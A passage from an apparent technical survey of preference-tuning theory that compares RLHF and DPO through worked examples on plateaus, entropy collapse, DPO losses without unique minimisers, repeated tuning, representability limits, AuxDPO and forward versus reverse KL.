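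The theorems therefore don't explain the experiments, but the experiments may still be useful for choosing data. Guo and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt, estimated PVar with a reward model, and trained on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model compares responses.

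| Model and dataset | Highest PVar | Random | Lowest PVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The standard error is usually 1 to 2 percentage points, so most of the individual differences could be noise. The consistent order across the four rows is better evidence. In another test, the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest PVar gave an uncorrected win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for the full dataset. This suggests that the other 90% added little, but it doesn't suggest that they did harm.

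Larger gradients are only one possible explanation. The experiments that compared halves of the data used the responses with the highest and lowest reward-model scores as the preferred and rejected responses. Prompts with high PVar tend to have a wide gap between these scores, so their labels are probably also more reliable. Selecting prompts by the reward gap alone did worse than selecting by PVar in all six of Guo and colleagues' comparisons, though again by only a point or two in most.

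### Entropy loss

Training can also plateau because the policy has become too deterministic. Researchers track this with the policy's entropy, usually the average entropy of its next-token distribution. If the entropy is close to zero, the policy gives nearly the same response to a given prompt every time, so its reward hardly varies.

Even with exact gradients, a policy can come to favor one of two equally good responses. Suppose it gives the two good responses 30% and 10% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time. The more common good response gains probability faster because the gradient contains the factor π(y). By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, the ratio between the two good responses has grown from 3:1 to about 24:1. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy would have the original 3:1 ratio. *PEAR* (2025) cites work by Cui and colleagues showing the same pattern in language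 models, where updates to high-probability, high-advantage tokens systematically lower entropy.

Most measurements come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to math or coding problems, so they may not fully apply to preference tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports one run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy fell further were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

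Entropy can fall because training is working, since a policy that has learned the right answers should assign them higher probability. According to earlier work cited in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), performance rises predictably as entropy falls, but low entropy also limits the size of the gradient. Improving performance this way therefore reduces the variety needed for further improvement.

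The choice of algorithm affects how fast entropy collapses. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several policy-gradient methods and found that entropy collapsed under GRPO, while the related methods DAPO and GSPO partly preserved it. RLOO performed best overall when every update used samples from the current policy.

Keeping entropy up does not guarantee progress, though. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) tested Clip-Higher, a change to PPO that lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more. It prevented entropy collapse, but performance still stalled later. Too much entropy can also drown the gradient in noise.

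### Telling a plateau from a local optimum

A stalled run looks much the same on a plateau as at a local optimum, so the best way to tell them apart is to change something and see whether progress resumes. The table compares the two-response plateau at p = 0.001 with the length example, where a single weight trapped RLHF at short answers.

| Change | Two-response plateau | Local optimum in the length example |
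|---|---|---|
| More steps | Succeeds after about 1,000 | Moves the policy further from long answers |
| More samples per prompt | Less noise, but the expected gradient is still 0.001 | No effect, since the gradient was already exact |
| Better start | About 14 steps from p = 0.1 | Succeeds from any θ above −0.50 |
| Exploration | Succeeds if good responses become common enough | An entropy bonus of weight 0.3 removes the trap |

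A better starting point can fix both problems. In the length example, two supervised steps of size 1 on the long answer move θ from −3 past the barrier, and RLHF then climbs to the global optimum. So when a short supervised phase works, we can't tell from that alone which problem it solved. Encouraging exploration with an entropy bonus doesn't settle the question either, because the bonus changes the objective and may remove a local optimum.

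Training for more steps distinguishes a plateau from a local optimum, but only if the run is long enough. A plateau can last longer than any realistic run, as the exponential lower bound for softmax policy gradient shows.

Sampling larger groups of responses tests whether noise was hiding a usable gradient. A group without a success gives no signal, because all its rewards are equal. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain a success, compared with 40% of groups of 512.

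Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued training a model with 1.5 billion weights that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 responses per prompt. Further training with 16 responses made its mathematics performance worse, but with 512 it improved again. More responses give a more accurate estimate of the gradient, which wouldn't have helped at a local optimum, so this is evidence that the model wasn't at one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they also doubled the model's context window for the continued training, which changes the problems it can solve.

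They also identified how small groups of samples can do harm. When most of the sampled responses are correct, raising their probability lowers the probability of correct responses that weren't sampled. For a token with probability p, the expected effect is proportional to p²(1 − p)^N, where N is the number of samples. At p = 0.01, going from 16 to 512 samples makes it about 150 times smaller. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000, small groups made some correct tokens less likely, while very large groups made every correct token more likely. The analysis covers a single update with independent token scores, so it describes a source of noise in training rather than the shape of a transformer's objective.

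## When the DPO loss has many minimisers or none

A DPO run can miss the RLHF optimum without getting stuck in a bad local optimum. If every response has its own freely adjustable score, the DPO loss is convex in the scores, so it has no bad local optima. But it may have no minimiser, or many minimisers that correspond to very different policies. In either case, "the global minimum of DPO" does not identify a single policy, and the result of training depends on where it started and when it stopped.

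### Labels that never disagree

If labellers always prefer one response to another, increasing the margin m always lowers the loss on that pair, so no policy with finite scores minimises it. Training approaches a limit where the rejected response has zero probability. Azar and colleagues point out that this limit is the same for every β. Here β affects only how fast the policy leaves the reference.

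This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer the first response and three people chosen at random label the pair, all three labels agree 52% of the time. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them looks unanimous.

With free scores, the loss on a prompt has no minimum exactly when the responses can be split into two groups that labellers compared with each other, and one group won every comparison between them. Azar and colleagues tested the simplest case, with three responses, one comparison per pair and a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave practically all the probability to the top response at every β they tested. A response that lost every comparison forms a losing group by itself, so DPO pushes its probability towards zero. Azar and colleagues expect this to be common in real data, where many responses appear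 only once.

The endlessly growing weights in Sasaki and Sato's linear model of DPO are another case of a loss without a minimum.

### Ratios without absolute probabilities

A comparison also doesn't determine the absolute probabilities of the two responses. Suppose both have a probability of 0.10 under the reference policy. One tuned policy gives the preferred response 0.20 and the rejected one 0.02, while another gives them 0.01 and 0.001. The preferred response is ten times as likely in both cases, so at β = 0.1 both policies have a margin of 0.23 and a loss of 0.585. But the first policy leaves 0.78 of the probability for other responses, and the second leaves 0.989.

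The loss also does not depend on which other responses receive that 0.989. If the policy distributes it in the same proportions as the reference does, the KL divergence from the reference is 0.18. If the policy puts all of it on one response with a reference probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.6. At β = 0.1, the penalty in the KL-regularised objective would be 1.36 for this second policy, but the DPO loss is the same for both.

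With unanimous labels, the two problems combine. The loss approaches zero whenever the rejected response's probability becomes negligible relative to the preferred one's, even if the preferred response's own probability has fallen to one in a billion. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), by Fisch and colleagues, concerns such degenerate policies. According to the summary in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity and often leave even preferred responses with almost no probability.

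### Mixed labels and full coverage

DPO has a unique optimal policy if labellers compare every pair of responses and sometimes disagree. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove this in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, assuming a prompt with a finite list of responses, unlimited data, and a sampling distribution that gives each response a positive chance of entering a comparison. At this optimum, each response's predicted win rate against sampled opponents equals its actual win rate.

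Their proof shows that the loss is strictly convex in the implicit rewards, apart from a constant that has no effect on the policy, so at most one policy minimises the loss. A minimum may not exist if some preference probabilities are 0 or 1, which their statement allows. If every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, a minimum exists. The earlier example with responses A, B and C meets this condition, which is why (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) was its only solution.

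A unique solution may still depend on how developers chose the comparisons. Chen, He and colleagues prove that the solution is the same for every sampling distribution if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier example of cyclic majority preferences, DPO returns the reference policy if all three responses are equally common in the comparisons. If the first makes up 60% of the samples and the other two 20% each, with a uniform reference and β = 1, the solution gives the three responses probabilities of 0.325, 0.248 and 0.426. The third response gains because most of its comparisons are now with the first, which it beats, and more data sampled the same way wouldn't remove this effect.

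### Repeated tuning

Developers often tune a model in several rounds. They collect new comparisons of the current model's responses and sometimes make the current model the new reference policy. Chen, He and colleagues analyse this process assuming that every round reaches its exact optimum, so optimisation error causes none of the problems they find.

Their model has two main settings. The first, α, is 0 if the original reference policy stays in place and 1 if the current policy replaces it after every round. The second, λ, is the share of compared responses that come from the current policy. For three responses in a circle, each beating the next with probability ½ + a, the even policy is a fixed point. With a uniform original reference, DPO moves away from this point and oscillates around it if

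α² + 16a²λ² / (3β²) > 1.

This happens for any β below 0.385 when majorities are two thirds, the reference is fixed and all responses are sampled from the current policy. For IPO, Azar and colleagues' alternative to DPO, the threshold is 0.096.

When preferences have a clear ranking, repeated rounds of training can instead collapse the policy onto the best response. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and each round's policy becomes the next reference, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so n rounds give the same optimum as one round with β/n. In the example with A, B and C, the probability of C rises from 0.529 after one round to 0.990 after five. Chen, He and colleagues prove a similar collapse for IPO under a broader class of ranked preferences.

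They also give conditions under which repeated DPO converges to one policy, but these are very strict. With three responses, β = 0.1, a fixed reference and uniform sampling for the rest of the data, the conditions allow the current policy to supply at most about 0.3% of the compared responses. In the circle with two-thirds majorities, oscillation begins only when that share reaches about 26%.

An experiment tested the theory by running the IPO version for 3,000 rounds on preference tables, each covering four responses and built from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. As α or λ/β increased, oscillation became stronger in the 118 tables with cycles, and collapse became more severe in 4,924 ranked tables. However, the experiment used a randomly chosen rating criterion for each pair of responses, which can itself create cycles. It also updated the response probabilities directly and didn't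 train a language model.

### Does DPO have more solutions than RLHF?

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that DPO has all of RLHF's solutions and some worse ones. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, for a given preference dataset, every policy that RLHF with PPO can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not PPO solutions. The theorem counts only exact maximisers as PPO solutions, so it does not cover a PPO run that gets stuck.

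The first half of the proof uses the same equality of losses as Azar and colleagues did. Because these losses are equal, PPO with the best-fitting reward model produces a policy with the lowest possible DPO loss.

The second half is a counterexample with three responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first beats the second. If the tuned policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is zero whenever b is zero. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimises it. PPO would return (1, 0, 0), because its KL penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to the third response.

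The counterexample has no best reward model, because a single comparison pushes the reward gap to infinity. Mixed labels would fix this. If labellers chose the first response 73% of the time and β were 1, DPO's minimisers would include (0.073, 0.027, 0.900), while PPO's only solution would be (0.731, 0.269, 0).

The zero in the reference policy is a more serious limitation, because a language model's softmax gives every response some probability, however small. When the reference policy has no zeros, any DPO minimiser is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, and no other reward fits the data better. PPO would return the same policy if the reward model happened to learn that reward. DPO and PPO therefore have the same set of solutions whenever a minimum exists, provided that the scores are free and every reward function is allowed.

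PPO and DPO differ in practice because training selects different minimisers. For PPO to raise the third response's probability from one in a million to 0.9 at β = 0.1, the reward model would have to score it about 1.5 points above the first. That is a large but possible error for a reward model, and smaller errors have much less effect because of the KL penalty. The DPO loss has no such penalty for responses outside the data.

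Xu and colleagues illustrated this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses, comparing only some of the responses for each prompt. DPO doubled the probability of one response left out of the comparisons, from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave omitted responses too high a reward, but PPO still learned the right answers. This is a single toy problem, and a larger reward error or a smaller β could have produced the opposite result.

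### How training selects a solution

If each response has its own freely adjustable score, a DPO update raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the other scores unchanged. In the example where both responses start at a probability of 0.10, training until the preferred response is ten times as likely as the rejected one gives them probabilities of 0.275 and 0.028, with 0.697 on other responses. Both policies considered earlier have the same loss as this one, but gradient descent from the reference policy would reach neither.

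If the scores are linear in the weights and a minimiser exists, gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the minimiser nearest its starting point. Every update is a linear combination of the gradients of the pairs' margins, so training never moves in a direction that leaves all the margins unchanged. This tendency towards nearby solutions is called the implicit bias of gradient descent.

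Staying close to the starting policy is a reasonable default, but it can't replace missing data. In the earlier example where labellers compare only A and C, gradient descent from the reference policy with free scores returns the RLHF optimum, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). This happens only because B's reward lies halfway between the other two. If B's reward were 5, the RLHF optimum would be (0.011, 0.957, 0.032), but DPO would still return the same policy. If training started at that example's other solution, (0.025, 0.900, 0.075), with the reference policy unchanged, the policy would barely move.

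Shared weights can turn the same bias into a problem. Suppose a prompt has three answers, containing one, two and five examples, and the model has a single weight that multiplies the number of examples. Labellers always prefer the answer with two examples to the answer with one, and nobody has compared the five-example answer with either. With β = 1, raising the weight has the following effect.

| Increase in the weight | DPO loss | One example (rejected) | Two examples (preferred) | Five examples (not in the data) |
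|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.233 | 0.384 | 0.383 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.063 | 0.171 | 0.765 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.987 |

The preferred answer becomes rare even though the loss falls at every step. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for this drop in the preferred answer's probability. It happens here because the difference between the two labelled answers points towards a third, which gains more from each update than the preferred answer does. Whether this is harmful depends on the third answer, which could be better than both or much worse.

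RLHF would have the same problem as DPO in this example. A reward model with the same single feature would give the five-example answer the highest score, and RLHF would have the same optimum as DPO for any given size of the weight. Including the five-example answer in the comparisons would fix the problem for both methods.

### Early stopping and IPO

If the loss has no minimum, the length of training effectively becomes part of the objective. Consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with free scores and unanimous labels. For very small steps, the margin after a training time T, the step size times the number of steps, satisfies

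m + e^m − 1 = 2β²T.

The table gives the log-odds of the preferred response, which start at zero.

| Training time | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 2.90 |
| 100 | 7.92 | 5.28 |
| 1,000 | 29.0 | 7.60 |
| 10,000 | 52.8 | 9.90 |
| IPO's minimum | 5 | 0.5 |

Neither DPO run settles. The run with the larger β moves further from the reference at first, because β also multiplies the gradient, but later the order reverses. A developer who stops at time 10 would therefore draw the opposite conclusion about how β affects the policy from one who stops at time 1,000. Early stopping gives a usable policy, but it depends on the learning rate and schedule as much as on the labels.

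RLHF has the same problem when fitting the reward model, since unanimous labels push the reward gaps to infinity there too. Azar and colleagues argue that underfitting prevents this. Developers regularise the reward model or stop its training early, so the gaps remain finite. The reinforcement learning stage then has a definite optimum, which further training can't overshoot. In DPO, a single training run has to both fit the labels and set the policy's distance from the reference model.

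IPO gives every pair a finite target. For each pair it minimises

( log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) )².

The margin, which is β times the difference of the two log-ratios, therefore has a target of one half. In the two-response example, the preferred response ends with a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1, however long training runs. Thus β again controls the distance from the reference policy.

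IPO restores a minimum where DPO has none, but it doesn't determine the absolute probabilities, and only broader data can make the solution unique. Azar and colleagues' uniqueness result for IPO requires full coverage, and they show that the loss has infinitely many solutions if one of three responses never appears in the data. At β = 0.1, the IPO loss for a single pair is minimised whenever the odds between the two responses have grown by a factor of about 148, whatever their absolute probabilities. In the earlier case of answers with one, two and five examples, the five-example answer could therefore still take over, as it can under DPO.

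Weight decay can also restore a minimum. So can treating each label as 90% reliable, which would put the minimum for a single pair at a margin of log 9, about 2.2. Neither change adds information about responses that nobody compared.

### Does the equivalence depend on the reference policy?

Yang and colleagues give a different reason why DPO and RLHF may disagree. For a given pair, let δ be the log of the preferred response's probability divided by the rejected one's. The optimal RLHF policy has

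δ_opt = δ_ref + Δr/β,

where δ_ref is the value under the reference policy and Δr is the true reward gap. Their Theorem 3.5 states that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if δ_ref is greater than −Δr/β for every pair in the data. In other words, the optimal RLHF policy must always give the preferred response the higher probability.

A single pair shows that the theorem is false for Bradley-Terry labels. Let δ_ref be −3, Δr be 1 and β be 1. The condition fails because −3 is below −1. The KL-regularised objective has its optimum at δ = −2, where the policy still favours the rejected response. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, they choose the preferred response in 73% of cases. The DPO loss is then lowest at a margin of 1, which also means δ = −2, so the two optima agree even though the condition fails.

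The proof that the condition is necessary starts from the optimal RLHF policy, raises δ slightly and shows that the DPO loss falls. But it counts only labels that favour the preferred response, and with those labels alone, a larger δ always lowers the loss, whatever the value of δ_ref. This step never uses the assumption that the condition is violated, so it would also imply that the methods differ when the condition holds. The other half of the proof instead treats the optimal RLHF policy as a minimum of the DPO loss, which requires labels in both directions.

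| Reference δ | Does the condition hold? | Labels | RLHF optimum with the true reward | DPO minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | No | Bradley-Terry | −2 | −2 |
| −3 | No | Always the same | −2 | None |
| 0 | Yes | Bradley-Terry | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Yes | Always the same | 1 | None |

Whether the methods agree depends on the labels and not on the reference policy. Even the rows where the DPO loss has no minimum compare DPO with an RLHF run that uses the true reward. If RLHF learned its reward from the same unanimous labels, its reward gap would also grow without limit.

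In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that DPO's algebra works for any sign of δ_opt, but claim that DPO keeps pushing δ upwards while the RLHF optimum may be negative. This is true when labels are unanimous, as they commonly are. They are also right that a falling DPO loss doesn't show that the policy has come to favour the preferred response. When the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, neither DPO nor RLHF reliably makes the policy favour the preferred one.

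Such pairs seem to be common. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in an UltraFeedback dataset violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The standard deviation of δ_ref was 46.7, while the average of Δr/β was only 0.20. Part of that spread probably reflects length, since a longer response has a lower total probability even if it is just as natural. The rewards are also probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale, where their average gap Δr of 0.02 would mean that labellers choose the better response only 50.5% of the time. A larger scale would reduce the share of violations but wouldn't eliminate them.

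They also argue that DPO can become trapped while δ lies between δ_ref and zero, because its gradient weakens as the margin grows. The weight on a pair is σ(−m), which is ½ at the start of training for any reference policy. At β = 0.1, a pair that starts at δ = −3 still has a weight of 0.43 when δ reaches zero, so it is not at risk of getting stuck. A pair that starts at −47 has a weight of 0.009 by then. With unanimous labels, gradient descent still increases δ, so this region is a plateau and not a local optimum. With Bradley-Terry labels, the minimum may lie inside this region, in which case it is correct to stop there.

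Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a bonus for large δ to the RLHF objective. An approximation then leads to a DPO-like loss that subtracts an extra term from each margin:

−log σ( m − γ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

With a positive γ, the gradient stays strong until the margin exceeds the extra term. For long responses, the formula can't work as printed. A hundred-token response whose tokens have a typical probability of 40% has a total probability of about 10^−40. The extra term would be so large that every pair kept its full weight throughout training, and the value of γ would hardly matter. Yet performance in the experiments varied considerably with γ, so the implementation presumably rescales these probabilities. The CPO loss also has no minimum when labels are unanimous, so its outcome still depends on when training stops.

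With an unaltered Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model, CPO had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO. The gap was much larger when Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the reference model on rejected responses from part of the dataset and then trained on the rest.

| Share of data used to corrupt the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
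|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO may therefore be a better way to recover from a bad reference policy. But these experiments didn't include an RLHF run, so they don't test whether DPO and RLHF diverge when the condition fails. Another comparison suggests that the condition doesn't explain CPO's advantage. Yang and colleagues replaced every negative δ_ref with zero before applying the DPO loss, which makes the condition hold for every pair with a positive reward gap. This version had a length-corrected win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge.

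## When the model cannot represent the optimum

RLHF and DPO can return different policies even when each finds the global optimum of its own objective. If the network can represent the optimum they share, exact training with either method reaches it. Otherwise, each method returns the policy its objective ranks highest among those the network can represent, and the two objectives rank imperfect policies differently. This is why the methods had different global optima in the length example.

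### Four cases

Shi and colleagues ask whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy network can represent the optimal policy. They assume unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, so any remaining difference between RLHF and DPO comes from what the networks can represent.

One small example covers all four combinations. Suppose a prompt has a formal answer and a casual answer, each with a reward of 1, and an answer that mixes the two tones, with a reward of 0. The reference policy produces each answer equally often, labellers compare every pair equally often, and β is 0.1. A restricted policy has a single weight θ, which gives the formal, casual and mixed answers scores of θ, −θ and 0. A restricted reward model has the same limitation, so the mixed answer's reward is always the average of the other two. The table gives the KL-regularised objective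 at each method's global optimum. The objective for the reference policy is 0.667.

| | Unrestricted reward model | Restricted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted policy | RLHF 0.959, DPO 0.959 | RLHF 0.667, DPO 0.959 |
| Restricted policy | RLHF 0.890, DPO 0.667 | RLHF 0.667, DPO 0.667 |

When only the policy is restricted, RLHF does best by committing to one of the good answers, at θ = 10 or θ = −10. DPO stays at θ = 0 because comparisons of formal with mixed answers favour a positive θ and comparisons of casual with mixed answers favour an equally negative one. The two cancel however large the reward gap is. Online DPO with the PILAF sampler also ends at θ = 0 in a version of the example with larger rewards.

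When only the reward model is restricted, the same cancellation makes it learn equal rewards for all three answers. Reinforcement learning then has nothing to improve, while DPO recovers the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues prove in general that, with exact optimisation, RLHF is never worse than DPO if only the policy is restricted, and DPO is never worse than RLHF if only the reward model is.

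If both fall short in the same way, the two methods return the same policy. Online DPO can beat either method because it collects comparisons between responses the current policy is likely to produce. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, β = 1 and θ limited to between −2 and 2, online DPO reaches an objective of 20.3, compared with 15.6 for the other two.

If the reward model and the policy both fall short, but in different ways, either RLHF or DPO can score higher, though the examples that prove this are contrived. In one, the reward model can represent only a slight and false preference for the formal answer. This happens to break the tie, so RLHF scores 0.729 and DPO 0.667. In an example where DPO scores higher, its lead is less than 0.00001.

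Shi and colleagues tested these rankings with the same GPT-2 Large model and harmlessness scorer as in their test of reward scales. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer block and output head. RLHF did better than DPO with a weak policy and a perfect reward model. DPO did better whenever the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was too. These results match the theory, but freezing layers also changes how easily a network trains, so the runs don't isolate the effect of limiting what it can represent. The runs also used online DPO, which had better information than a reward model trained on a fixed dataset if its fresh pairs were labelled with the true reward, as in the theory.

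### Why the policy has the harder job

For a language model, the case of a good reward model and a limited policy is probably the more realistic one. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it also has to anticipate what will follow. Under the optimal policy, each token's reference probability is multiplied by exp(q/β) and normalised, where the value q of a token that doesn't end the response is

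q(token) = β log E[ exp( q(next token)/β ) ],

and the average runs over the reference policy's choices of the next token. For the last token, q is the reward of the whole response.

Suppose that only the second of two tokens affects the reward, which is 1 if that token is good and 0 otherwise, and let β be 1. If the reference policy follows a first token with a good second token half the time, that first token has a value of 0.62. If it does so only 10% of the time, the value is 0.16. The reward doesn't depend on the first token, but the optimal policy still has to prefer one first token to the other. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is why developers can often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT, for instance, used a reward model with 6 billion weights and a policy with 175 billion.

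The same difference can make DPO need more data, even when both networks can represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues study responses of two tokens, with d features per token, where only k of the features of the first token affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity. A DPO policy can't, because the value of the first token also depends on how the reference policy continues, which can involve all d features. With n preference pairs, the average squared error in the reward gaps is, up to constants,

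- at most k log(d)/n for a reward model that may use only k features,
- at most √(k log(d)/n) for a reward model with a penalty that favours few features,
- at least d/n for DPO, once n is around d² or more.

The size of the advantage depends on how sparse rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned reward model needed between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, the first bound is only about 2.4 times smaller than DPO's. Finding the best k features is also computationally hard in general. The second method is practical, but its bound is no better than d/n at the dataset sizes for which the DPO result holds. The theorem therefore proves an advantage for an idealised reward model, but not for the usual kind, trained without a sparsity constraint.

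Their experiment gives more practical support. They trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs, once as an ordinary reward model and once with DPO. When data were scarce, the reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. This shortfall comes from limited data, so more comparisons would reduce it, but more comparisons of the same kind would not help the restricted policy in the previous example.

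### When clean data make the policy worse

In the example with two equally good answers, DPO fails to improve the policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also make the policy worse. Its example uses the same one-weight policy and uniform reference, but the rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so the casual answer is now the best and the mixed one the worst. Labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the amount of data is unlimited.

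Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the formal and the mixed answer. The formal answer's reward is 1 higher, so DPO matches the data by setting θ to 1/β. Raising θ makes the formal answer more likely, which fits the data, but it also makes the casual answer less likely. The table shows the result for β = 1.

| Solution | θ | Formal | Casual | Mixed | Expected reward | KL-regularised objective |
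|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, formal and mixed only | 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| DPO, casual and mixed only | −2 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.995 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

In the second row, DPO has reversed the preference between the two better answers and lowered the expected reward below that of the untuned model. The loss is convex in θ, so this minimum is global. Gopalan and colleagues state the result for large β, where they can treat the implicit reward as linear in the weights, but in this example the reversal happens at any β.

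DPO moves the wrong way only when the pairs are strongly imbalanced. If the other two pairs are equally common, comparisons between the formal and mixed answers must make up more than about 65% of the data. Sampling both answers from the uniform reference policy would make all three pairs equally common, and DPO would then improve the policy. But a dataset often contains responses from other models, whose developers had no reason to balance the pairs for this policy. The failure can occur even with good coverage, since the reference policy gives every answer a probability of one third.

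Gopalan and colleagues explain the result as a projection. The policy class can express only some reward functions as implicit rewards, and DPO selects the one that minimises

Σ n(y, y′) · KL( true preference between y and y′ ‖ preference predicted by the implicit reward ),

where n(y, y′) is the number of times labellers compared y with y′. If the class contains the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the errors have to go somewhere, and the counts determine which pairs get them. More data collected in the same proportions would only fix the wrong answer more precisely.

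### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy starts from how RLHF handles a reward that the policy can't express. When β is large, the solution stays near the reference policy and depends only on how the reward varies with the changes the policy can make. In the one-weight example, this gives

θ ≈ Cov(r, f) / ( β · Var(f) ) = −0.5/β,

where f is 1, −1 and 0 for the formal, casual and mixed answers. Adding a correction δ to the reward has no effect on this solution if δ has zero covariance with f under the reference policy.

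AuxDPO adds such a correction to the implicit reward in the DPO loss, as an extra trainable number for each response. In the example, δ must be the same for the formal and casual answers. Subtracting 2 from every reward leaves (0, 1, −1), which is the sum of an implicit reward of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and a correction of (0.5, 0.5, −1). This sum can match all three preference probabilities exactly, so the solution is θ = −0.5/β regardless of how common each pair is, as long as every pair occurs. If labellers compared only the formal and mixed answers, δ could account for the whole reward gap between them and θ could take any value.

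At β = 10, the solution has a θ of −0.050, close to RLHF's −0.053. At β = 1, its θ is −0.5 and RLHF's is −0.995, so it is only about half as far from the reference. Preference tuning often uses a β of 0.1 or less, where the approximation may be poor.

AuxDPO also has a problem in large networks. It estimates the constraint on δ from the responses in the dataset, and a large network usually has many more weights than the dataset has responses. If the responses' gradients are linearly independent, every correction must be zero to satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The algorithm penalizes violations of the constraint instead of forbidding them, so the corrections can be nonzero, but the theory doesn't cover their effect in that case.

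AuxDPO still did well in the experiments. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model answered 39.3% correctly after AuxDPO, 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before tuning. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro, the scores were 52.0% for AuxDPO and 46.6% for DPO. IPO beat AuxDPO in at least one test with a smaller model. These comparisons show that the extra variables can help, but because they don't include RLHF, they don't show that the variables bring DPO closer to RLHF's solution.

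### Forward and reverse KL

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two methods as differing in the direction of a KL divergence. RLHF minimises the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_opt), as the earlier rearrangement of the KL-regularised objective showed. The reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so it heavily penalises responses that the policy gives often and the optimum gives rarely. The forward KL, KL(π_opt ‖ π), averages over the optimal policy's responses, so it heavily penalises a policy for rarely giving responses that the optimum gives often.

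Both divergences are zero at π_opt, so the direction of the KL matters only when the policy can't represent π_opt. In the first example, with two equally good answers, the optimal policy splits its probability between formal and casual. The one-weight policy has the lowest forward KL at θ = 0, where it covers both good answers but gives the bad one a third of the time. It has the lowest reverse KL at θ = 10 or −10, where it almost always gives the same good answer. Researchers call the first behaviour mean-seeking and the second mode-seeking.

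Ji and colleagues prove that DPO follows the gradient of the forward KL, but only for a generalised version of DPO. It compares many responses to a prompt at once, weights them by a reward model's scores, and matches the forward KL as the number of responses goes to infinity. Ordinary DPO uses pairs, and its solution can be quite different. With rewards of 2, 3 and 1, the forward KL has its minimum at θ = −0.68, whereas DPO can end anywhere from −2 to 1 depending on which pairs are common. Gopalan and colleagues' weighted projection is the more exact description of ordinary DPO. (They call it a reverse-KL projection, but the true preferences come first in their formula, which makes it forward in Ji and colleagues' terms.)

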